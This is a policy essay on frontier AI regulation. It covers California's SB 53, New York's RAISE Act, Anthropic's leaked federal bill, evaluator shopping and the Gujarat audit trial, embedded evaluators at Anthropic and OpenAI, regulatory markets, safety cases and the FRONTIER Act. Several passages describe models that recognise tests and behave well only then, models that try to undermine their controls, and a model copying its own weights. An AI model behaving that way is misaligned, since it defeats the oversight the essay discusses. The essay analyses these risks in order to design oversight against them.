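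The penalties also shrank. Under SB 1047, a first violation that caused serious harm could have cost a developer up to 10 percent of what it had spent on computing power to train the model. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $20 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and wrote that its requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". This is a fair defence of the law, since the law stops those companies from quietly abandoning the practices and makes less careful ones adopt them. But Anthropic was also conceding that the law would require the leading companies to do little that was new.

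Still, SB 1047 never became law, so SB 53 did not strictly take protections away from Californians. Newsom had already refused a ban on dangerous releases, and legislators had to choose between a weaker law and another veto. They could at least have written the weaker law to tighten automatically, for example by adding a gate once the state had the staff to run one.

### What New York removed from RAISE

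In June 2025 the New York legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of SB 53.

The amended law has no such prohibition. It also cuts the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they were: a first violation can now cost $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. It does create an office to oversee developers, which the June version did not.

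Under the June version, the state could have gone to court to stop Alder from launching a model that the company's own staff expected to cause 200 deaths. By dropping the prohibition, New York gave up its best legal ground for acting before anyone died.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Four months earlier the company had called for government power over releases. In The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, Khan compared the proposal to aviation testing, with a government able to block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed.

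The draft made blocking much harder than that. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk also had to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, and had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

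The Commerce Department would have to ask the federal district court in Washington, DC, to issue the block. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that no other federal department or agency could suspend the model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators. Courts usually uphold an agency's technical findings if the evidence reasonably supports them, but under the bill a judge with no training in AI would have to weigh the evidence independently.

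Commerce would probably struggle to use this power against Alder. The success of 15 out of 500 test attacks doesn't show that any particular disaster is close. Even if the model helped criminals carry out 1,000 break-ins costing $800,000 each, the total damage of $800 million would be below the limit. The word "imminent" causes trouble even for larger disasters. If a judge took it to mean "likely", a one-in-ten chance of a $50 billion disaster would not justify a block, although the expected loss would be $5 billion. And before a launch, criminals don't yet have the model, so it is easy to argue that nothing is imminent.

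Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, also noted that the draft required the court to consider how a block might harm the developer, its users and the public, but not how the public might suffer without one. The draft was also written to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a dangerous model. Hashim objected that Commerce could never set standards for what counts as a safe model, so any tightening would need another act of Congress. However, Hashim considered the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on security, escaped models and automated AI research.

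Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse, though the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". The damage thresholds came directly from California law. The draft would leave the government's national security powers and export controls in place.

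The fear of abuse is reasonable, because the Commerce Department had used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. A court would have made the department explain itself. But Cimino's assurance about export controls weakens this defence, because officials who wanted to act arbitrarily could use those controls again, so the draft would mostly have restrained officials who followed the new procedure.

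Borrowing the threshold from California's SB 53 justifies it less than it might seem, because the draft bill would use it for a different purpose. SB 53 uses the figure of 50 deaths or injuries to determine which risks a developer must study and report, while the draft bill would use it to determine which models the government could stop. A limit that is sensible for reporting may be far too high for stopping a model, since a model that would kill 40 people should not be on the market either.

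Cimino compared the court procedure with emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz replied that the workplace safety law lets the government get a temporary order without first notifying the employer, so officials can remove the danger before arguing about it. Mowshowitz wants the same sequence for AI models, with a quick appeal for the developer. This seems the better way to prevent abuse, because a developer loses only some sales if its model is wrongly blocked for a week, but a mistaken release may be impossible to undo.

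Cimino promised only one firm revision. Anthropic would make it clearer that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. Cimino also said it was "probably time to re-evaluate" the damage thresholds and offered to discuss the blocking power further, but did not commit to changing either.

### When the deadline passes

OpenAI's proposal of 2 June 2026 for a federal law would weaken a gate by letting a developer launch without penalty if CAISI, the federal testing body, ran out of time for its compulsory evaluation because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints". Even a completed evaluation could not block a release.

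Khan reviewed the proposal later that month for the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group, and objected that the rule "binds least when capacity is thinnest". Suppose CAISI has one team, each evaluation takes 20 days and the deadline is 30 days. If Alder, Birch and a third company all submit models on the same day, CAISI finishes the first evaluation on day 20 but needs until day 40 for the second and day 60 for the third. The other two models therefore go on sale on day 30 with their evaluations unfinished. This could happen without any company planning it, although a company with a worrying model might prefer to submit it in a busy month.

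Khan suggests matching CAISI's funding to its workload or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. In the example, a 30-day extension would let CAISI finish all three evaluations. The law should also pause the deadline while a developer is withholding access or information, because otherwise the developer could use up the time by delaying.

American drug law once had a default of this kind. Under a 1938 act, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. When the maker of thalidomide applied in 1960, FDA official Frances Kelsey kept the drug off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. Other countries approved thalidomide, and thousands of babies were born with severe defects. The United States avoided a similar disaster largely because of her persistence.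 In 1962 Congress changed the law to require the agency's approval before a new drug could be sold.

But without a deadline, an agency could block a model indefinitely by never finishing its work, and it wouldn't have to give a reason that anyone could challenge. Khan accepts that denying a single government censor the power to block a company's release is a legitimate aim. Giving the agency a fixed extension, and making it justify any further delay to a court, would address most of this concern without releasing untested models.

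Under OpenAI's proposal, the evaluations would become compulsory only once CAISI had enough expertise and staff, but Congress could override state laws on frontier safety as soon as the act passed. Khan warns that this could leave a period when the state laws are gone and the federal system doesn't yet work. Alder could launch during that period with less oversight than it has now.

### Correction or retreat

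Some revisions are necessary. Nobody in 2023 knew how to measure whether a model was close to helping someone build a weapon, and Anthropic's early thresholds were partly guesses. Its first policy required tests to give warning before a model became dangerous, with a margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective computing power. A year later the company admitted that its methods couldn't make such predictions with confidence, so keeping the rule would have meant its staff pretending that they could.

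A rule can also misdirect effort. The person who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some old requirements had been "distorting our safety efforts". Holmstrom and Milgrom described this problem, in which a reward for one task draws attention away from the others.

The argument about competitors is harder to judge. In Gan's model of an AI race, a company that holds back alone reduces the danger much less than a common rule would. If Anthropic had halted while others continued, it might have lost its influence over the industry and its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. But as a critic replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong pointed out, the same reasoning was available in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and already had competitors. If the commitment had always depended on what other companies did,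 the policy could have said so from the start. The person who led the rewrite conceded that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression.

When a company breaks a safety commitment, it can also weaken trust in other companies' commitments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some outsiders now consider all such commitments worthless and asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" Regulators should likewise be wary of a halt that depends on a company's continued willingness, because it is least reliable when competition is fierce, which is also when a halt would matter most.

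The reason a company gives for a revision is a useful clue to whether the revision is a correction. Anthropic's stated reason for narrowing its security standard in 2025 concerned the danger, but its main reason for dropping the pause in 2026 was competition, and the danger had not become smaller. Dropping the pause might still have been wise, but the company can't defend it as a better estimate of what is safe.

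The timing of a change also affects how credible it is. Alder may be right if it decides that 99 percent is too strict before testing its model, but if it decides this the day after the model scores 97, an outsider has little reason to believe it. The direction of changes over several years is weaker evidence. If a company sets its rules by honest guesses, they should turn out too lax about as often as too strict, so a long series of loosened rules is suspicious. But a company that deliberately started with cautious rules would also loosen them more often than it tightened them.

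A regulator could deal with most of this without judging a company's motives. It could let Alder revise a threshold at any time, but only for models that Alder has not yet tested. Alder could then argue that 95 percent is enough, publish its evidence and use that figure for its next model, while the current model would still need 99 percent. If the old threshold contained an obvious mistake, Alder could get an exception by persuading an outside body that gains nothing from the launch.

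## Who tests, who audits and who pays them

Alder's own staff ran the 500 attacks, counted the 15 that succeeded and wrote up the result. A regulator has to trust their count to enforce a test as a condition of release, or their write-up to enforce a process duty. In either case, the regulator could ask for an outside review, but a reviewer whom Alder chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient.

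Alder could ask around and hire the evaluator with the most forgiving reputation, without bribing anyone. This is called evaluator shopping. Even if every evaluator is honest, Alder could hire several and submit only the best result, much like repeating a test until it passes. Evaluators who want more work also have a reason to be lenient, because they will notice which of them gets hired.

### The Gujarat trial

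The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India that has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit since 1996. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied this system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year to measure its air and water pollution.

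Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper one cost around 40,000 at the textile factories that made up most of the sample, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. This happened even though the rules looked strict. Auditors needed a certificate, which the state could withdraw if they filed false reports, and an audit firm could work for the same plant for only three years in a row.

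Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to try a different system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They assigned about half the plants to it at random for two years, 2009 and 2010, and left the rest under the old rules. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not switch to another.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever they reported.
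- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

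The researchers also sent the colleges to some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. At those plants, 29 percent of the audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to make such a false report. Auditors under the old rules had understated pollution by 0.30 standard deviations on average, and the reform reduced that understatement by 50 to 70 percent.

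Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and again found that auditors were more honest when their pay didn't depend on pleasing the plant.

Plants in the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, which could include cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit.

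The trial tested all four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed, although other evidence from the second year suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped. The reform also did little about the roughly 30 percent of plants that submitted no audit in a given year. Auditors still booked their visits in advance, so a plant could turn on its pollution controls just for the day.

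### What carries over to AI

An AI law could copy much of this. Alder and its competitors could pay into a fund, a public body could assign each of them an evaluator, and a second team could repeat part of each evaluation.

Suppose an evaluator reports that Alder's safeguards stop 97 percent of attacks when they stop only 90 percent. The second team tries 100 similar attacks and flags the report if seven or more succeed. It would flag this false report about 88 percent of the time, and an accurate report of 97 percent about 3 percent of the time. Alder would have to keep an exact copy of the system that the first evaluator tested, so that it couldn't blame any difference on an update.

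A judgment that a model won't cause a catastrophe is much harder to recheck than a smoke measurement, which anyone with the right equipment can repeat ten days later. Two competent evaluators can study the same model and honestly disagree about whether it might escape its developer's control, and it may never become clear which of them was right.

That makes the fourth part of the reform risky to copy. In Gujarat, an auditor whose reading differed from the back-check was probably wrong, but an AI evaluator who finds a danger that the second team missed may be better at the job. A bonus for agreement would give evaluators a reason to withhold unusual findings.

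Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which the authority secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. They thought back-checks were a good substitute in Gujarat, but this method might suit AI better. A regulator could train a copy of Alder's model to misbehave in one hidden way and give evaluators both versions without saying which was which. An evaluator who missed the planted flaw would have to explain why, while finding it would show skill at detecting that sort of flaw, though perhaps not the sort that arises by accident.

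Gujarat also had plenty of auditors. In the first year, 42 firms worked at the plants in the trial, whereas only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model in depth. If there were only three, Alder could stay on good terms with all of them, so random assignment would achieve little. The Gujarat regulator could also punish a plant after reading an honest report, but SB 53 would let Alder launch however bad the report was.

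### Company staff, officials and private firms

Self-testing has advantages because Alder's staff know the model best and can test it months before any outsider sees it. But they are also most likely to know which tests would embarrass the company, and they work for managers who want to launch. A sensible rule would require their tests but not treat them as sufficient.

Companies already use some outside testers. OpenAI has supported independent testing of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests in areas including deception, cyberattack and the planning of laboratory work. These tests add expertise, but OpenAI coordinates them, so they don't solve the problem of evaluator shopping.

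Government testers have no client to please, and they can use classified knowledge of weapons that private firms shouldn't have. But they may struggle to match AI companies' salaries, and they answer to politicians, who may want a launch to go ahead or a disfavoured company to wait. CAISI also depends on voluntary agreements for access to models. Even if taxpayers fund a tester, it has some reason to soften its findings about a company's current model if it needs that company's permission to test the next one.

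Private evaluators can pay staff more and specialise. The FRONTIER Act would have the government license auditors, while Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have let evaluators certify themselves. Licensing should at least keep out incompetent auditors, but it is a weak protection if companies still choose and pay their auditors. Gujarat's auditors were certified, and 29 percent of their audits under the old rules contained false reports of compliance.

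### Evaluators inside the company

Since autumn 2026, two companies have also tried having an outside organisation's staff work inside the developer. Apollo Research argued in September that meaningful testing requires employee-level access. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators ongoing access of this kind, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks.

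Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six members have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. The company can't veto their conclusions, however, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

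Three weeks later METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which shows how far a right to publish extends in practice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster, which would be bad for its business and possibly for safety. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

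A committee of the British House of Commons then asked about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the full report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". So the public has an auditor's report that no outsider can check. Letting a few officials read the full version under a duty of secrecy would solve much of this problem without helping Anthropic's competitors.

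Redactions don't always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It notes that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, named four assessors with separate tasks: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. METR will study misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its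 own priorities within that run.

The terms of Apollo's agreement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), limit what it can do with a tip from an employee. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. This right is useful, but readers may not be able to guess what the employee said.

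Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether they can see more than the agreement covers. They will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish their results on it. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

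| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Continuing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, and approved employees | A handful of models, selected tests and records of past runs |
| What the company can keep out of a report | Sensitive information; in the November study, anything non-public | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
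| What the evaluator can reveal about these limits | Whether its findings depended on redacted information | How redactions and refusals to confirm affected its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether redactions affected its conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported in September that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors made them public. A delay makes sense when the problem is a way around the safeguards that criminals could copy. But if Alder planned to launch next week, a month's delay would mean that customers bought the product before hearing about the problem. A better rule would let Alder delay the technical details while the evaluator published its conclusion straight away.

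Critics think OpenAI's programme falls well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, called the promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

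### Access instead of fees

Money is probably not the main source of pressure on these evaluators. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, beyond the use of its computers and offices. METR relies on donations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. Goodfire's position is less clear. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, which looks a lot like contract work to Mowshowitz, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down.

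The developer controls the evaluator's access. A plant in Gujarat could hire a different auditor the next year, and an AI company can similarly let in a different evaluator, or none. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff for the job. Bank supervisors, by contrast, work for the government and don't need the bank's permission to stay.

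Gyges also doubts METR's independence, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such close ties to a client's staff might have to turn down the audit.

METR's record is better than this criticism suggests, because METR has publicly faulted a company whose goodwill it had reason to keep. A review it published in May 2026 found that Anthropic had not adequately supported part of its argument that the risk from automated AI research was low (METR, 2026). METR published an updated review alongside the original and expected Anthropic to revise its report.

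But Anthropic had chosen to let METR in, and a company with more to hide could choose someone else or nobody. A central pool of money wouldn't solve this by itself. The law would also have to give the assigned evaluator a right of entry and stop the developer from ending the visit because it disliked the report.

### Regulatory markets

Under Clark and Hadfield's proposal for regulatory markets, Alder would have to buy oversight from a private regulator but could choose among several competing ones. The government would license only regulators that showed they could achieve the results it wanted, such as keeping the rate of successful attacks below a set maximum. It would take away the licence of any regulator whose clients missed the targets.

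Under Gujarat's old system, the state could decertify an auditor it caught lying, but it rarely had good information about who was lying. In a regulatory market, by contrast, the government would measure results itself, so a regulator that attracted clients by being lenient should eventually lose its licence.

Judging regulators by results works for harms the government can count, but it would take far too long for rare disasters. Suppose each company under a lenient regulator has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, compared with 0.5 percent under a strict one, and each regulator oversees five companies. The lenient regulator would have about a 90 percent chance of a year without a catastrophe, and the strict one about 98 percent. A government that judged them by results would usually renew both licences. It would need earlier evidence, such as whether each regulator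 found flaws that officials had planted.

How the government pays private regulators also matters. Paying them only for each unsafe system they catch can defeat the purpose, according to *Both eyes open*, a model of such a market by Bova, Di Stefano and Han. AI companies learn how closely each regulator checks and adjust their behaviour. A careful regulator's clients become safe, which leaves it nothing to catch and no reason to invest in better methods.

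Suppose careful oversight costs a regulator 2 units a year, and the regulator earns 10 for each violation it catches. Once its clients behave well, a careful regulator has no violations to catch and loses 2 a year. A lazy regulator is better off, since it spends nothing and earns nothing.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed an unsafe system they should have caught. With a payment of 10, a careful regulator keeps 8. A lazy regulator's clients cut corners, and if the government discovers this half the time, the regulator can expect only 5. In this example, the careful regulator earns more as long as the government finds more than one in five of the failures.

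In a regulatory market, the government still needs enough testers of its own to repeat a sample of the private regulators' work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

### An industry standards body

Another option is a standards body for the AI industry, an idea under discussion since a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Such a body could write common tests for all developers and update them as models improve.

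The main arguments for an industry body are speed and expertise. A government agency may need years to write a rule and defend it in court, while an industry body could replace an outdated test in weeks. It could pay salaries that attract people who know how frontier models work, and developers might tell it about dangers they wouldn't discuss with a competitor. It could also run a central pool like Gujarat's, collecting a fee from every developer and assigning evaluators itself.

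American stockbrokers have long had a similar arrangement. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body funded largely by the firms it oversees, writes rules for brokers and punishes those who break them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it and has to approve most of its rules.

The worry is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is meant to control. Suppose five developers have safeguards that stop 99, 97, 96, 95 and 90 percent of attacks, and they decide the pass mark by majority vote. If none will vote for a mark that its own model would fail, the highest mark that can win a majority is 96 percent, even if 99.9 percent is necessary. The developer at 90 percent would be outvoted, but it could leave if membership were voluntary.

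Capture can also make rules too strict in the wrong places. Large companies might favour an expensive test that they could afford and a new competitor could not, whether or not it made anyone safer.

It would therefore be much safer to have an industry body write the tests than to have it judge who passes them. The government could let the body write and update the tests, but make membership compulsory, set the fees by a fixed formula so that no company could threaten to withhold them, and choose the pass mark itself. Government testers would also have to repeat some of the body's evaluations without warning. If they kept finding more successful attacks than the body had reported, the government could take the job away from it.

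## Rules that combine results and process

Whoever tests Alder's model, legislators still have to decide for which dangers to require a result and for which to require a process. By Coglianese and Lazer's conditions, requiring a result is suitable when the regulator can measure the harm, and requiring planning is suitable when it can't but is able to judge the plans. Regulators can measure some of AI's catastrophic risks but not others.

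### Matching the rule to the threat

Cyberattack comes closest to meeting the conditions for an outcome rule. Testers can give Alder's model a practice network and see whether it breaks in, and another team can repeat the test. The regulator has to keep replacing the practice networks as models improve, but making release depend on the test makes sense here.

Nobody can run the equivalent test for a biological weapon, because that would mean making one. Testers rely on substitutes, such as OpenAI's virus-shell task, whose link to the danger is uncertain. A release condition can still use such tests if the law treats a doubtful result as a sign of danger. The law could also require specific protections as a minimum, such as the programs that Anthropic uses to screen conversations about weapons. These protections may become outdated, but developers could add better ones.

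An outcome rule is poorly suited to loss of control. A model may behave well because it recognises the test, so a pass mark could favour models that are best at recognising tests. A process duty can at least require Alder to record what its model does, limit the passwords the model can access and investigate alarms. The regulator can then test those controls directly. For instance, an inspector could run a harmless program that imitates a model copying its own weights, and measure how long Alder's staff take to notice.

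Theft is a danger even if Alder never launches. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that merely storing a powerful model's weights could pose an unacceptable risk. The regulator can test security by hiring a team to try to steal the weights. It can also require particular security measures, because methods of protecting computers change more slowly than methods of training models.

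Automated AI research is the hardest case. A company can estimate how much its models speed up its own research, but nobody has shown what speed is safe. The speed depends on the company's staff and computers as well as the model. A pass mark for the model would miss much of this, which is one reason some recent proposals limit when a company may use a model instead of limiting its test scores.

One law could contain all of these rules, but the regulator would still have to judge Alder's plans for controlling its model. Coglianese and Lazer's example of meat inspectors shows how badly regulators can judge a company's plans.

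### A safety case for Alder's model

A safety case gives the regulator something more definite to judge than a plan. Alder would make a claim about its model, such as that selling access to it won't make it much easier for criminals to shut down a hospital. It would then divide that claim into smaller ones, give evidence for each and argue that together they establish the main claim.

| Alder's claim | Alder's evidence | A reviewer's possible objection |
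|---|---|---|
| The safeguards stop at least 99 percent of attempts | They stopped 496 of 500 test attacks | 500 attacks are too few to show this |
| Alder bans attackers before they succeed | The monitoring program closes an account after five suspicious requests | Attackers can open new accounts |
| Nobody will steal the weights and remove the safeguards | A hired team tried for a month and failed | The team had no help from an insider |

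Alder argues that an attacker can't get past the safeguards, can't keep trying until the safeguards fail, and can't steal a copy of the model. A reviewer could reject the case by rejecting any of these claims. The second claim depends on banning attackers' accounts. If the safeguards block 99 percent of attempts, and attempts are independent, an attacker who is banned after five attempts has about a 5 percent chance of succeeding. With 20 accounts, the attacker can make 100 attempts, and the chance rises to 63 percent. The reviewer could therefore accept the 99 percent figure and still reject the case.

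Alder might respond by checking customers' identities to make opening a second account difficult, and then resubmit the case. A pass mark of 99 percent would not have revealed this weakness. A duty to write a plan might have revealed it, but would not have required Alder to fix it.

Some people who want much tighter control of AI also criticize safety cases. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to a system in which a company must halt development if outside auditors find its case unconvincing. Westover argues that blocking dangerous deployments does not address other dangers, such as the theft of a company's research discoveries, and may come too late to slow the company down. Westover also argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Westover expects auditors to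 fall back on unprincipled judgments, under heavy pressure to let progress continue, so that companies carry on as before with "a stamp of approval".

This argument applies better to loss of control than to Alder's hospital case. Another team can check each step of the hospital case, and an objection about accounts has a practical answer. Evidence that would establish that a model isn't hiding its intentions is far harder to specify. An honest reviewer might have to refuse every such case until the science improved, and the rule would then in effect halt releases. Westover worries that the reviewer would give in instead. Legislators could make that less likely by stating in advance what evidence is never enough by itself, such as good behaviour in tests that the model recognised as tests.

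### Anthropic's June framework

The law that Anthropic proposed in June 2026 combines process duties with a power to act on the findings. It would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development. These companies would assess the dangers of biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and automated research. They would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would review it publicly.

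Anthropic offered several options for enforcement. In one, a government agency could act against Alder on any of four grounds:

- Alder has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had an interest in the outcome.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly.
- Alder's assessment or the evaluator's found that a model in use poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.

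The last ground concerns the danger itself, while the others concern the quality of the process. The process grounds may be the most useful part of the proposal because they are much easier to prove. If Alder gave its evaluator two days and no access to the monitoring program, the agency could act without first showing that the model was dangerous. Under SB 53, a poor process usually leads to a fine at most.

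The agency could seek fines, or a ban on deploying further models until Alder corrected the violation. Limits on a model already in use are reserved for "extreme cases". Alder might therefore keep selling a model that its evaluator had judged unsafe while the agency blocked the model's successor, even if the successor were safer.

Anthropic also suggested ways to prevent officials from abusing these powers. One would forbid the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. If the evaluator thought that 97 percent was good enough, officials who disagreed could challenge only the evaluator's qualifications, independence or access. The evaluator would then effectively decide whether to block a model, and one that Alder had chosen might be reluctant to do so. To reduce this danger, the framework suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, especially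 when the stakes are high.

Court enforcement is another option. The agency would have to sue, but in an emergency it might impose a temporary remedy that would lapse unless a court upheld it. Mowshowitz wanted a similar sequence when Anthropic's leaked bill made it very difficult to block a model.

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, six weeks after the leak, Anthropic's chief executive asked for stronger powers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes in more detail:

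- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models.
- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit would prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement.
- The law would moderate how quickly capabilities advance across the industry.

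Under the testing principle, the government could block a launch, training or internal use that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". It would not have to wait for an evaluator to declare the model dangerous, as it would under the most restrictive version of the June framework, and the disaster would not have to be imminent, as it did under the leaked bill.

Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. That would help Alder challenge a decision, but the process alone wouldn't establish whether 97 percent was acceptable. Legislators would have to define unacceptable risk or assign someone to define it, and that choice will probably matter more than the principle.

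In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) considers the principles a step in the right direction but thinks they rely too much on domestic rules. In Lifland's view, making the risk very small requires a slowdown of many years. The American lead over China is much shorter, so the slowdown would probably need an international agreement.

A UK House of Commons committee discussed both evidence before release and a power to stop a model in its November report, *Guardrails for growth* (HC 689). The two depend on each other because officials would need early evidence to judge whether to stop Alder, and the power to act on that judgment.

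### The FRONTIER Act

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July text from Rep. Jay Obernolte, is the most detailed American attempt to combine the two kinds of rule. It gives developers more duties as they grow. The Act's figures for revenue and spending are totals for the previous three years.

| Tier | Which companies | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Have begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report on each new model by its launch; report safety incidents |
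| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; pass on summaries of internal risks; hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed evaluator |

If Alder is in the top tier, two outside bodies will examine its work. An auditor checks whether Alder followed its framework, and Alder may not tie the auditor's pay to the result. A licensed evaluator judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. A company that perfectly followed a weak framework would pass the audit, but the evaluator could still find the framework inadequate. The evaluator must report at least every six months, and each report goes to the government and Alder at the same time, so Alder can't keep a bad report from the government.

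Under the bill, an evaluator would also lose its licence if models it has verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This should discourage false reassurance, but it also gives a cautious evaluator a reason to list every conceivable weakness.

#### Whether the benefits outweigh the risk

Under the bill's unusual definition, safeguards are acceptable if they are good enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of each. Suppose an evaluator expects Alder's model to bring $20 billion in benefits and puts the chance of a $500 billion catastrophe at 1 percent. The expected loss is $5 billion, so the safeguards are acceptable. At a 5 percent chance, the expected loss would be $25 billion and the safeguards would be unacceptable.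 Nobody can yet estimate the chance of a catastrophe that precisely, so two careful evaluators could easily reach opposite verdicts.

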